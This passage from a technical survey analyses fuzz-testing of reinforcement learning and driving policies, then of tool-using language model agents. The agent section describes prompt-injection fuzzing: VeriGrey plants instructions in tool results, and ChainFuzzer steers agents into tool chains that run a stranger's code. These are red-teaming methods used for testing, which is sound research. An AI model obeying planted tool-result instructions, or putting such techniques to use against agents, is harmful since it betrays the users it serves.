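The validation policy's failure rate is 2.5% on random tests, the same as CaRL's, but 25% on the fuzzer's tests. The check finds 47 of the 62 avoidable crashes (76%) under random testing and 167 of 317 (53%) under fuzzing. It therefore undercounts avoidable crashes most for the method that is best at finding hard starts, which could distort a comparison between fuzzers. The validation policies in Kang and colleagues' study probably faced harder tests too, since MDPFuzz more than doubled the rate of counted crashes in CARLA.

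More reference policies would help, because one success is enough to show that a crash was avoidable. They help most if they have different weaknesses, since policies trained on the same reward in the same simulator may all hold their speed at (13, 5).

### When one success is luck

All this assumes that the environment repeats exactly. If it doesn't, the reference policy may succeed because the random events were more favorable in the second run.

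Suppose that even the best policy fails from some start 90% of the time, and that both the tested policy and the reference policy are this good. If each runs once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the tested policy fails and the reference succeeds. If the fuzzer finds 1,000 such starts, the oracle reports about 90 bugs in a policy that has none. With five equally good references, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the number of false reports rises to about 370.

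A check based on a single run can also miss a real bug by chance, because a reference policy that succeeds 90% of the time still fails one run in ten.

Fixing the random events only partly solves the first problem. If the reference policy then succeeds, the failure was a seed-bug, which can still be due to bad luck. A better check is to rerun both policies from the reported start with new random events. If the reference succeeds in 27 of 30 runs and the tested policy in 3, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The original pair of runs should not count towards the total, since the tester picked that start because the two results differed. Kang and colleagues report no repeat runs of their validation policies.

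### Reference drivers in simulation

Testers of driving software can often use a different setting of the same software as the reference. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if another configuration of the car's path planner avoids it. This test needs no expert judgement about traffic, and it shows developers which settings would have avoided the collision.

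Nishiyama and colleagues combined this approach with a separate reference policy. After a collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times. They then tried up to 100 combinations of three planner settings, including how wide an area in front of the car the planner watches. If none avoided the collision, they handed the car to a policy that picks the action with the lowest threat:

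threat(*s*, *a*) = P(failure | the car takes action *a* in state *s*, then follows a baseline policy).

The baseline drives at random, and a neural network estimates the threat. At each step, the policy samples 30 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated threat. The simulator is deterministic, and the other vehicles can react to changes in the car's actions.

In 60,000 simulated drives through intersections, the tested planner failed 511 times. New settings avoided 241 of these failures, and the separate policy avoided another 136. If a tester had tried only new settings, those 136 failures would have seemed unavoidable. Some of the 134 failures that neither method avoided may be avoidable too.

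Nishiyama and colleagues chose a two-second limit because restarting earlier could change the whole course of the drive. But no reference policy can undo a mistake made before the restart. In the run from (12, 4), restarting two steps before the crash puts the car at (4, 4), from which every policy crashes. Two seconds may still be enough in most traffic. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) estimates that an ideal system acting about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of its generated accidents.

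A success after many attempts can also be misleading. With 100 settings to choose from, one may avoid the collision only because the car drives more slowly and reaches the crossing after the other vehicle has gone. The collision was avoidable, but the planner may have had no observable reason to drive slowly. The same setting may also cause collisions elsewhere. In one failure that Nishiyama and colleagues examined, the car braked behind a stopped vehicle, then accelerated into it because it was monitoring too narrow an area. A wider area should have prevented this, but they warn that it could affect the car's driving in other situations. Slides from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) likewise state that no configuration of the path planner is best, and describe a search for settings that resolve several collisions at once.

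### The competent and careful driver

Regulators usually ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision, which is a lower standard than the best possible policy. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways, to limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex describes two computer models of such a driver, which testers can use to decide whether a collision was preventable.

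Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the models handle a cut-in, where a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The first model, the competent and careful driver model, works as follows:

1. It notices the cut-in when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
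3. It brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds.
4. It reaches its full braking rate of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the car is 10 metres per second faster than the vehicle cutting in, which keeps a constant speed. The car gets 11.5 metres closer during the 1.15-second delay and another 9.5 metres closer while braking to the same speed. The modelled driver avoids the collision if the gap was at least about 21 metres when they noticed the cut-in. With a smaller gap, the collision counts as unpreventable, and an automated car would not be at fault for it by this standard. A driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only 16 metres.

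The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. Neither model can steer, so neither can show that steering would have prevented a collision.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving in the United States. In each one, the driver had avoided a vehicle that cut in. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let a model take over. When there was no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

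| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | later in 27 | earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

The first model's three crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. The model reacts only to that vehicle's position and always takes the same time to react, however urgent the situation. If regulators used the model to judge these three events, an automated car could pass despite crashing where an ordinary driver did not.

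The second model may be too strict a standard. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. If it brakes at a slight drift that a careful human would ignore, it may avoid a later collision that the human could not, and that collision would then count as preventable.

The sample is small and contains only events in which the human drivers avoided a crash, so neither model could have avoided more crashes than the drivers did. It also leaves out drivers who avoided a crash by steering. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably no more careful than average, which makes the first model's slow reactions harder to defend.

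The human standard has applied more widely since June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)), but do not settle which reference driver to use. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based standard or both, with no option presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same collision.

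### Searching for the gap between two policies

So far, the second policy has judged failures after the search found them. It can also guide the search towards starts with high regret, the tested policy's shortfall from the best one. Since the best policy is usually unknown, testers can estimate regret with the best policy they have:

regret(*s*) = V^ρ(*s*) − V^π(*s*).

Searching for high regret, unlike searching for low reward, does not favour impossible starts, because the reference policy does badly there too. If stopping in time is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0, the car's regret is 1 at (12, 4) and 0 at (6, 4). The drawback is that regret is also 0 at (13, 5), where the two policies share a weakness.

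Dennis and colleagues used this idea to generate training environments in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). In their method, PAIRED, one network designs environments while two agents learn to solve them. The designer's reward is the second agent's result minus the first agent's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that this discourages unsolvable environments, where regret cannot exceed 0.

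Calò and colleagues found a similar advantage in driving tests. Their sequential method first searched for a collision and then for planner settings that would avoid it. The first search sometimes found collisions so severe that no settings could prevent them. Their combined method searched for both at once and found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the sequential method found none.

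Estimating regret is harder if results vary between runs. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) gives the estimate used in PAIRED, which takes the second agent's best result over *M* runs and subtracts the first agent's average:

regret ≈ max(*R*₁^ρ, …, *R*ₘ^ρ) − mean(*R*₁^π, …, *R*ₘ^π).

Using the second agent's best run inflates the regret estimate when results depend on luck. Suppose both agents succeed in 10% of runs from some start, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second agent has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, so the estimate averages 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, although the true regret is 0. A search guided by this estimate may collect starts where the result is mostly chance. Comparing the two agents' average rewards would remove the bias, though a tester would need more runs to measure small gaps.

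The second agent also limits what the search can find. If the second agent stops improving, the designer can only expose weaknesses that the second agent doesn't have, so training no longer pushes the first agent to surpass it. Hidden information can also stall the search, as in the earlier example of the two T-shaped mazes. Beukman and colleagues developed an alternative, ReMiDi, with which agents kept learning in experiments where ordinary regret search stalled.

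## Does training on the failures found make the policy safer?

Developers can use the failures a fuzzer finds to retrain the policy or to build a monitor that warns of similar failures. Retraining is also a test of the fuzzer and the oracle, because if the failures they find are avoidable and typical, training on them should make the policy fail less often in general. Kang and colleagues tried both uses with the BipedalWalker policy. They ruled out MountainCar because overfitting is likely on such a simple task, and CARLA because training would have taken over a month.

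### Retraining on a fuzzer's crashes

The policy trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores past steps. Kang and colleagues filled the buffer with 90,000 steps from the policy's original training and 10,000 steps from runs in which one fuzzer had caused a crash. They made each crash step ten times as likely to be sampled as a normal one, so crash steps made up slightly more than half of the samples. After 50,000 updates to the network, they ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours with the same seeds and settings.

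They also ran each retrained policy on 1,000 random tests they had set aside. The original policy had failed 16 of these (1.6%). The last two columns give counts converted from their percentages. A failure is "new" if the original policy had passed that test.

| Source of the crashes | Crashes found before | Crashes found after | Change | Failures in 1,000 random tests | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
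| Quality-diversity search | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Diffusion-based generator | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0% | 17 | 13 |

Five of the six methods found fewer crashes after retraining, but only two of the retrained policies failed fewer random tests. Most of the failures after retraining were new. For example, after training on crashes from quality-diversity search, the policy failed 19 tests, only 4 of which were among the original 16 failures, so retraining had fixed 12 failures and introduced 15. For each of the six policies, retraining fixed 10 to 14 failures and introduced 9 to 20.

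Some of the fixed and new failures may have little to do with the crash data. A tiny difference in one step can determine whether a walking robot falls, so almost any change to the network might replace one set of rare failures with another. Retraining on normal steps alone would show how large this effect is, but all six policies trained on crashes. The differences in the totals are also small. Even the worst result, 10 failures fixed and 20 introduced, would occur about one time in ten if retraining were equally likely to fix or cause a failure.

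### Fewer crashes in a policy that is no safer

A fuzzer's crash count can fall sharply while the policy becomes more dangerous, because the fuzzer doesn't test situations in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a small group of starting states makes up 0.2% of random tests but 30% of a fuzzer's tests. If retraining halves the failure rate from those states but raises it slightly everywhere else, the fuzzer can find fewer crashes even though the policy fails more often in random tests.

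| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the narrow group | 50% | 25% |
| Failure rate elsewhere | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Failure rate in the fuzzer's tests | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| Failure rate in random tests | 1.6% | 1.9% |

After retraining, the fuzzer finds 45% fewer crashes, but the policy fails more often in ordinary use. Kang and colleagues therefore also tested each retrained policy with the other fuzzers. The table shows the change in the number of crashes, with a minus sign meaning fewer.

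| Source of the training crashes | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Diffusion-based generator | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| Diffusion-based generator | +27.6% | +15.3% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
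| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15.1% | +30.7% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the 41.5% improvement for quality-diversity search to its varied crashes. The last column makes this doubtful, because quality-diversity search found even fewer crashes after the policy trained on crashes from four of the other five methods. It seems to find fewer crashes after almost any retraining, so the 41.5% may be due more to the search method than to the crashes used for training. CureFuzz's count, which already seemed to have a built-in limit, stayed between 785 and 804 whichever crashes the policy had trained on, so its result of 0% is weak evidence that its crashes are useless for training.

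The column for random testing is the best guide to general safety because random testing isn't biased towards any group of starts and runs far more than 1,000 tests in 12 hours. By this measure, training on crashes from quality-diversity search made the policy worse, and training on CureFuzz's crashes made it worst. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because these crashes are too unlike ordinary situations. The two random measures sometimes differ. After training on crashes found by random testing, the 12-hour count fell by 8.1%, but failures in the 1,000 tests rose from 16 to 26, which could be due to chance.

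Training on crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced crashes under every fuzzer, by amounts ranging from 2.0% for CureFuzz to 79.5% for quality-diversity search, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 17.5%. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes, the fewest of any method, so useful training data doesn't require a large number of crashes. Kang and colleagues attribute its success to the removal of similar runs, but each method supplied the same number of crash steps. If they drew these steps evenly across crashes, each SeqDivFuzz crash contributed about 118 steps and each MDPFuzz crash only one, so training on longer stretches of each run could also explain SeqDivFuzz's success.

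### Warning of a crash before it happens

Kang and colleagues built the monitors by training classifiers to recognize crashes from 25 consecutive steps of observations and actions. They trained one classifier on each method's crashes and tested it on crashes from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100%. The false positive rate, the share of normal samples flagged as crashes, was below 1% in 28 of the 36 combinations and never above 5.2%.

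These accuracy figures depend on the share of crashes in the data. Crashes made up 30% of the samples, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. A monitor can also have high accuracy and still miss many crashes. The classifier trained on random testing's crashes was 93.2% accurate on CureFuzz's data, with a false positive rate of only 0.24%. Nearly all its errors must therefore have been missed crashes, amounting to about 22% of the crashes in that data.

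In use, crashes are much rarer and the monitor has to check the whole run. Suppose it divides each 300-step run into 12 separate windows, with a false positive rate of 0.24% per window. If its errors in different windows are independent, it raises a false alarm in about 2.8% of successful runs. In 1,000 random runs of the original policy, it would raise about 28 false alarms and at most 16 correct ones.

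The crash samples also came from the last 25 steps before the fall, while the normal samples came from random points in successful runs. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize a robot that is already toppling. An alarm at that point is useful for recording failures, but it can prevent a fall only if the robot can still recover.

### Showing the policy what would have worked

Crash data record what went wrong but not a better course of action. To supply one, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, use steps from successful runs. When an agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* fails a safety test, they collect steps from successful runs that passed close to the same place. They then retrain the agent on a mixture of these steps and its own, gradually raising the share from successful runs to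 half.

On the game's third level, one round of repair nearly eliminated test failures, but the agent then got stuck at a point that the tests didn't cover. A second round, with examples from near that point, fixed this and kept the failure rate low. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused so many elsewhere that overall safety fell. The second round fixed most of the new failures. Simply training the agent for another 15,000 games did not make it safer on either level, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone.

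A plausible cause of the failures elsewhere is that a policy trained only on repairs overuses the actions common in them. *AeroRSI* (2026) describes this problem in drones that navigate by following instructions. If many repairs involve turning, the drone starts to turn where it should fly straight. The paper's training method therefore also includes states from successful flights, where it trains the policy to keep doing what it already does.

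### Starting training from confirmed bugs

A developer can also let the agent practise from the states where it fails. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, do this during the original training, and use only states that a variant of the π-fuzz oracle has confirmed as bugs. Before training, they generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one easier than the other. They test the policy on these pairs at regular intervals, running it *N* times from each state. If the easier state earns less reward in all *N* comparisons, they count it as a bug and add it to a list of possible starting states for training. A state that fails several rounds of testing appears on the list several times, so the agent practises from it more often.

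Each training run starts from this list with probability

*p* = *α*(1 − Δ),

and otherwise from an ordinary start. Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest. If three runs earn 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, Δ is 0.15. With *α* = 0.5, the setting for five of the six tasks, *p* is then about 43%. When rewards fluctuate more, *p* falls and the agent returns to ordinary starts more often.

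Eniser and colleagues compared policies trained with and without this method that earned similar rewards. The method clearly reduced the number of bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway, and slightly reduced it in two grid games. Results were mixed in BipedalWalker and an intersection-crossing task. The researchers suggest that on hard tasks the agent forgets how to handle ordinary starts while it practises from bug states. The method also produced slightly fewer high-reward policies.

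Eniser and colleagues generate the pairs once, then use them both to supply training starts and to count bugs. The agent may therefore have learned to handle those particular states without becoming safer in others, a weakness the bug counts share with a second run of the same fuzzer. Tests on a new set of pairs would show whether the agent is safer in other states too.

### Does it help to leave out unavoidable failures?

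There is a good theoretical reason to filter unsolvable scenarios out of the training data. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that in an unsolvable traffic scenario, the car receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't help the policy tell good actions from bad ones. They argue that it can also make the car overly cautious in normal traffic. They use a rule-based expert driver to steer their scenario generator towards dangerous situations that a car can still escape. Their full method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, but it also matches the difficulty of scenarios to the policy's current ability, so filtering can't explain the whole reduction.

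*FREA* (2024) likewise guides its generator away from collisions that no driving policy could avoid. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for situations where a car could avoid a crash within the physical limits of braking and steering, but the tested policy crashes. In its experiments, training on these situations consistently lowered later crash rates. This is good evidence that avoidable failures are useful for training, but it doesn't show whether adding unavoidable ones would have done harm.

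Gros, Müller and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. Their agent drives a car around a grid where the controls sometimes fail, and they compared two rules for choosing where to start training runs. One favours states where the policy often fails, and the other favours states with high regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy.

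Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time in a narrow alley where no policy could do better, and 60% of the time on an open stretch where 90% is possible. The failure rule gives the alley a priority of 0.5 and the open stretch 0.4. The regret rule gives them 0 and 0.3, so the agent practises where it can still improve. In the experiment, agents that used regret reached the goal significantly more often. A related version of the method that did not use regret spent too much of its training in a part of the map where success was harder.

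This supports filtering, but only on one map, which Gros and colleagues designed to make the difference visible. Their regret estimate can also be wrong, because it treats the best result the policy has previously achieved from nearby states as the best possible one. If the policy has always failed in some area, its estimated regret there can drop to zero even though a better policy would succeed. The agent then stops practising where it most needs to.

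Neither of the other retraining experiments tests the filter. Kang and colleagues had already removed every crash that their validation policy couldn't avoid, and Eniser and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training. A direct test would retrain the same policy once on all crashes and once on only the confirmed ones, then compare the two retrained policies on new random tests.

Filtering could also remove useful training cases if some failures are worse than others. In the car and wall example, no policy can avoid the crash from a gap of 6 at speed 4. But the tested policy hits the wall at speed 3, while a car that brakes at every step hits it at speed 1. If the reward depends on the speed of impact, the policy can still learn to brake earlier by training from this start.

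## How is fuzzing applied to language model agents that use tools?

A language model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command that edits a file. The model reads the request and calls a tool, then uses each result to choose its next step until it replies. Like a driving policy, the agent makes a sequence of decisions, and a single bad one can make the whole task fail.

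For an agent that uses tools, the state is the conversation so far plus everything outside it that the tools can read or change, such as files and bookings. The agent observes only the conversation, so it knows about a booking only if the user mentions it or a tool returns it. Its actions are messages and tool calls. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a language model with its settings, and the code that connects them. Changing any of the four can change the policy.

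Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight to Friday. A tester can vary three things:

- **The request:** the customer also accepts Saturday if Friday is full.
- **The records:** another passenger has taken the last seat on Friday.
- **The tool results:** the seat search times out or returns yesterday's numbers.

The first two set the starting situation, as the fuzzers for driving policies do. The third changes the run partway through. Pang and colleagues avoided this in driving because it can produce impossible events, but it is easier to justify for agents that use tools, since real tools time out and return old data.

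### What counts as a new run

Almost every conversation is worded differently from earlier ones, so a fuzzer that kept every new conversation would keep nearly all of them. Code coverage doesn't help either, because an agent program can run the same code when it reads a file as when it overwrites one, as *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's fuzzer therefore tracks the sequence of tool calls.

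VeriGrey adds an input to its pool if it leads to a new sequence of tool calls. It then mutates the input once for the new sequence, once more if the run used a new tool, and once more if it included a new step from one tool to another. Suppose all earlier runs found the booking, checked the seats and changed the booking. A run that cancels the booking before checking the seats is new in all three ways, so its input gets three mutations. A run that checks the seats twice but uses no new tool gets two. One weakness is that VeriGrey's record of a call includes its arguments. If it compares these exactly, a slightly reworded search also counts as new.

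Bhardwaj proposes five coverage measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Tool | Share of the available tools that the agent called |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
| State | 1 − *e*^(−*k*/*λ*), where *k* is the number of distinct simplified states and *λ* is the number expected |
| Boundary | Share of the tools' extreme parameter values that the tests tried |
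| Model | Share of the supported language models that the tests used |

The overall score is the geometric mean, so a test suite that scores 0 on one measure scores 0 overall.

The number of possible paths is usually unknown. Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If a tester has seen 40 paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 60 paths and the coverage is 67%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 63 and the coverage falls to 65%. A fuzzer that rewarded only increases in coverage would discard this run despite its new path.

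Bhardwaj argues that higher coverage should reveal more faults, but the experiments contain no deliberately introduced faults against which to test this.

### Does guidance find more failures?

VeriGrey provides the closest comparison of guided and unguided fuzzing on agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The fuzzer plants an instruction in the data that a tool returns, and the test fails if the agent follows it instead of the user's request. Each of 97 campaigns ran the agent up to 100 times. The table shows the percentage of planted tasks that the agent, using GPT-4.1, carried out at least once.

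| Version | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7 | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6 | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Without its special mutation | 44.0 | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Simpler fuzzer without either | 37.7 | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

The feedback helped most on hard tasks, where it doubled the success rate. Hard tasks often take more steps, and the feedback favours inputs that take the agent further. But the mutation that ties the planted task to the user's request made a larger difference overall.

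The 11-point gain from feedback may not be due to coverage guidance alone. VeriGrey also shows the tool calls from a failed attempt to the language model that writes the next one. Those tool calls could help even without a rule about novelty, and turning off all feedback seems to remove them too. The simpler fuzzer also mutates earlier inputs, so it isn't a purely random baseline.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used coverage guidance to test 16 multi-agent applications, tracking which of their tasks the agents perform and in what order they speak. It found 5 crashes and 56 other failures, while three older fuzzers found between 2 and 6 crashes each and no other failures. But the older fuzzers detect only crashes, while FLARE uses language models to compare each run with a description of the intended behaviour. Because the oracles are unequal, like the two collision detectors in the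 MORLOT experiment, the results can't show how much the search itself contributed. When Hui and colleagues replaced the language model inside FLARE with another, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67.

When there isn't time to run every existing test, testers have to choose which ones to run. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. For an agent using GPT-5.2 Codex, random choice found 27.4 failures, while letting a language model pick tasks that looked difficult found 53.0. Methods that compared the tasks' wording generally did worse than random choice. The success of picking difficult-looking tasks agrees with Lin and colleagues' results for difficult starts, though some of the hardest tasks may be impossible.

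### Faults in the tools

Many fuzzers in this area find faults in the software around the model. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tests the tools directly. Every tool comes with a description, written for the model, of what the tool does and what each argument means. If a tool is described as opening files in only one folder, its code should reject any path outside that folder.

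ToFu turns such promises into checks. A language model matches each argument to one or more of 74 prepared checks, such as one for file paths and one for web addresses. ToFu then calls the tool with many unusual values and uses the checks to detect broken promises, so the final verdict doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools on 273 servers and found verified bugs in 343 tools, about one in ten, across 118 servers.

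These tests are ordinary fuzzing with better oracles, and no agent makes any decisions in them. Like other fuzz tests, they run fast and are easy to replay, but they can't show whether an agent would ever call a tool with the arguments that expose a bug.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for vulnerabilities that appear only when an agent combines tools. For example, an agent that has to fix a bug may search the web, download a script, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer. ChainFuzzer works in three stages:

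1. It reads the tools' code to find those that can pass their input to a risky operation, then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that input.
2. It writes a request that should lead the agent through this chain of tools. If the agent leaves the chain, a language model compares the run with the intended one, identifies the cause, such as a missing file, and repairs that part of the request.
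3. It places test data at the start of the chain and checks whether it reaches the risky operation and has an unsafe effect.

In a sample of 200 chains, the repairs raised the share of runs in which the agent completed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. ChainFuzzer counts a request as stable after five successes in a row. This is a weak test on its own, because a request that works only 80% of the time would pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

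Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to find 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Without the repairs, ChainFuzzer found only 96. ChainFuzzer writes requests to lead the agent down a risky path, so these results show what the combined tools allow, but not how often an agent would take that path in ordinary use.

### Faults in frameworks and settings

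Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that connects models, tools and stored data. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) fuzzed three popular frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, by generating inputs that follow the framework's rules but are unusual in some way.

A crash is a poor oracle for testing agent frameworks because a framework should raise an error when a programmer misuses it. The fuzzer LogicHunter instead gives each suspicious result to a language model agent, which reads the documentation, inspects the code and runs small experiments before deciding whether the result is a bug. About 91% of the reported bugs were real. LogicHunter found 40 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Long and colleagues describe framework bugs as conventional software defects, because most decisions about planning and tool use are made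 in the applications built on the frameworks.

The 56 failures that Hui and colleagues found with FLARE had more mixed causes. Eleven came from badly set stopping rules or turn limits. In one video-making application, the settings prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the agent that finished the video could not end the run, and the program got stuck in a loop. Better decisions by the model would not have fixed this. Another 15 failures came from agents that did not follow their instructions. For example, one agent had to analyse property listings in Rome but used data for Milan.

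FLARE also varies the language models and the randomness of their output. This can reveal whether an application works with different models, but each change produces a new policy, so a resulting failure may not occur in the version the developer intends to use.

### Errors in the responses

AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, tests how agents cope with technical faults. It intercepts the language model's responses before they reach the agent program, then delays, empties, cuts short or corrupts them. It has 65 fault settings. The table shows how far four agent systems' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell on average across the faults, in percentage points.

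| Language model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, which passes its work through a fixed series of steps, lost the most with all four models, but the order of the other three systems varied. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other models. These figures don't support the project website's claim that the ranking is identical for all four models.

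Cutting a response short did more damage than returning an error, because an agent program can detect an error and try again but may mistake a shortened response for a complete one and pass it to the next step. These failures show weaknesses in how the program checks and retries responses. They provide little evidence about the model's decisions, because the program never received what the model wrote.

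Other testing tools alter the results that the model receives from its tool calls. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduces wrong content, delays and badly formatted results. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests five agent setups with 12 types of fault. On average, the agents passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool call went wrong and about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. A failed test counts against an agent only if the agent could have noticed or worked around the problem.

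### What carries over from fuzzing policies

Mutating inputs and keeping a pool of promising ones also works well for language model agents that use tools, as VeriGrey shows. A language model usually has to make the mutations, because changing letters at random rarely produces a sensible request. Random baselines are just as useful for testing these agents, but few of the fuzzers include one.

Fuzzers run far fewer tests on language model agents that use tools than on BipedalWalker. MDPFuzz ran about 359,000 BipedalWalker tests in 12 hours, while a VeriGrey campaign had at most 100 runs. ChainFuzzer took 68 hours to test its 20 applications and used 121 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The extra analysis that slowed down some fuzzers on BipedalWalker would matter less here, as in CARLA, unless the analysis also calls a language model.

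Distances between states are harder to replace. MDPFuzz's sensitivity measure depends on the size of the change to the initial state, which is hard to define for a request. Changing "Friday" to "Saturday" alters one word, but the new request may require different flights, prices and rules. Comparing sequences of tool calls avoids this problem, although it shows only whether two runs differ, not by how much.

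Betten and colleagues' test cases depend on exact replay, which is also often impossible with language model agents. A tester can usually restore an agent's files and records, but the model may generate different words each time, and its provider may update it without notice. A recorded run can still show which tools the agent called and whether it broke a rule, but not what it would have done if a tool had returned something else.

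### How many repeated runs are enough?

Without exact replay, a tester can learn little about an agent's reliability from a single pass or failure. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time on some task, and a new version fails 20%. If the tester runs each version 20 times, there is a 25% chance that the new version fails no more often than the old one in those runs.

Bhardwaj uses a standard formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

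*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, *z*₂ is 1.282. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, this gives

*n* = 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 215.

The tester therefore needs about 430 runs in total, or 215 new ones if enough runs of the old version are already on record.

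| Failure rates | Runs per version, 80% chance of detection | Runs per version, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 47 | 65 |
| 10% and 20% | 155 | 215 |
| 10% and 15% | 538 | 746 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,824 | 2,527 |

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with an expensive model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, 430 runs would cost $2,150 to $6,450, and the result would apply to only one task. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can be better to run more tasks a few times each when estimating average success over many tasks.

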